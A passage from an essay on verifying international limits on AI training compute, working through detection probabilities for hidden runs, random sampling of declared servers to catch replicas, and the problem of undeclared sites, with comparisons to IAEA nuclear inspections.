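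The need for secrecy makes cheating harder under such a system. Cankaya argues that an open enemy can attack as often as it likes, but a government that wants to appear compliant has to hide every attack. A single detection is enough to expose it, and an AI training run that lasts for months gives inspectors many chances.

Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each day of noticing a prohibited run. If the run uses 10,000 chips, it needs 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, and inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing it in that time. Half the time they would notice within 69 days, with about a quarter of the work done. If the government uses 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days and the chance falls to 25%. A site ten times as large should be easier to find, but the daily chance would have to rise to about 10% to bring the total back to 95%. The calculation treats each day's chance as independent,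 which overstates the chance of detection if the site is well hidden.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the nuclear standard carries over:

- There is no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg. A compute threshold could serve as one, but better algorithms would keep lowering the amount that matters, while the plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.
- A model doesn't become useful only when its training ends. A developer can save and use a copy that is three-quarters trained, and copies are far easier to hide than plutonium.
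- Inspectors' findings have to lead to action in time. In the Supermicro-linked case this took about ten months, and that was inside one country's legal system.
- A government can stop hiding when it is nearly finished. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month.

An expulsion is less of a failure than it looks, because it gives warning. Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how much work the government still has to do. An agreement could add to that work by requiring large sites to keep their chips in small, poorly connected groups, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for other reasons. A government that broke out of the agreement would then have to rewire its data centres before it could train a large model efficiently.

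Timely detection seems a reasonable standard for the largest runs at known sites, and for large new sites that nobody has tried hard to hide. It's much less convincing for runs spread across small hidden sites.

### Checking a sample of servers

Inspectors don't need to examine every server at a known site. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 servers, but has moved 100 of them elsewhere and put replicas in their place, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro-linked case. Inspectors draw 30 at random and test them. The first has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. If it is, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance that all 30 are genuine is

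(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (871/971) ≈ 4%

So the inspectors find at least one replica about 96% of the time. How many servers they should test depends on how much missing computing they are willing to overlook. If each server holds eight chips that run at the speed used earlier, 100 missing servers could do about 10^25 operations in a year, which is the EU's threshold:

| Replicas among 1,000 servers | Chance that 30 random tests find one | Operations the missing chips could do in a year |
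|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 10^25 |
| 10 | 26% | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3% | 10^23 |

Thirty tests are therefore enough for a threshold of 10^25 at a single site. The inspectors would have to test about 260 servers to have a 95% chance of catching ten replicas.

The result depends on who chooses the sample. If the operator picks the 30 servers, it can take them all from the 900 genuine ones, and the inspectors will find nothing however carefully they test. The operator can do this less obviously by limiting where the inspectors go. If all 100 replicas are in a room it has closed on grounds of national security, a random sample from the other rooms will include none of them. A claim of secrecy can do as much damage as a forged record, even if everything the inspectors see is genuine. The inspectors should draw the serial numbers themselves, from the full list, after they arrive.

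The chance of detection also depends on how well inspectors can recognise a replica. If their test recognises only 80% of replicas, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls only slightly, from 96% to 92%. But if the inspectors accept photographs of the servers, as one auditor of Company-1 allegedly did, the chance may be close to zero.

### Sites that nobody declared

A random sample from a list of servers can show that the list is accurate, but even a large sample cannot show that it is complete. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Sampling helps with the first, which is accounting for all the work at known data centres, but not with the second, which is establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

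Until the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material Iraq had declared and reported no diversion. After the war, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at the same complex they had been visiting. The agency later obtained wider powers to request information and visit undeclared places in countries that agreed to those powers.

Iraq also illustrates the opposite danger, which is acting on ambiguous signs. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief, before the 2003 invasion, that it had weapons of mass destruction. An inspector who finds a replica server at a known site has physical evidence, but someone looking for an undeclared site may have only a warm roof on an infrared image or a shipment of chips that doesn't match customs records, and both can have innocent explanations. Cankaya therefore wants governments to agree in advance on a series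 of steps, each requiring the suspected country to disclose more, until both sides can tell a fault from a violation. Nobody has yet written such a procedure for AI compute, and a government with a hidden site would have a strong reason to dispute each step until its training run was finished.
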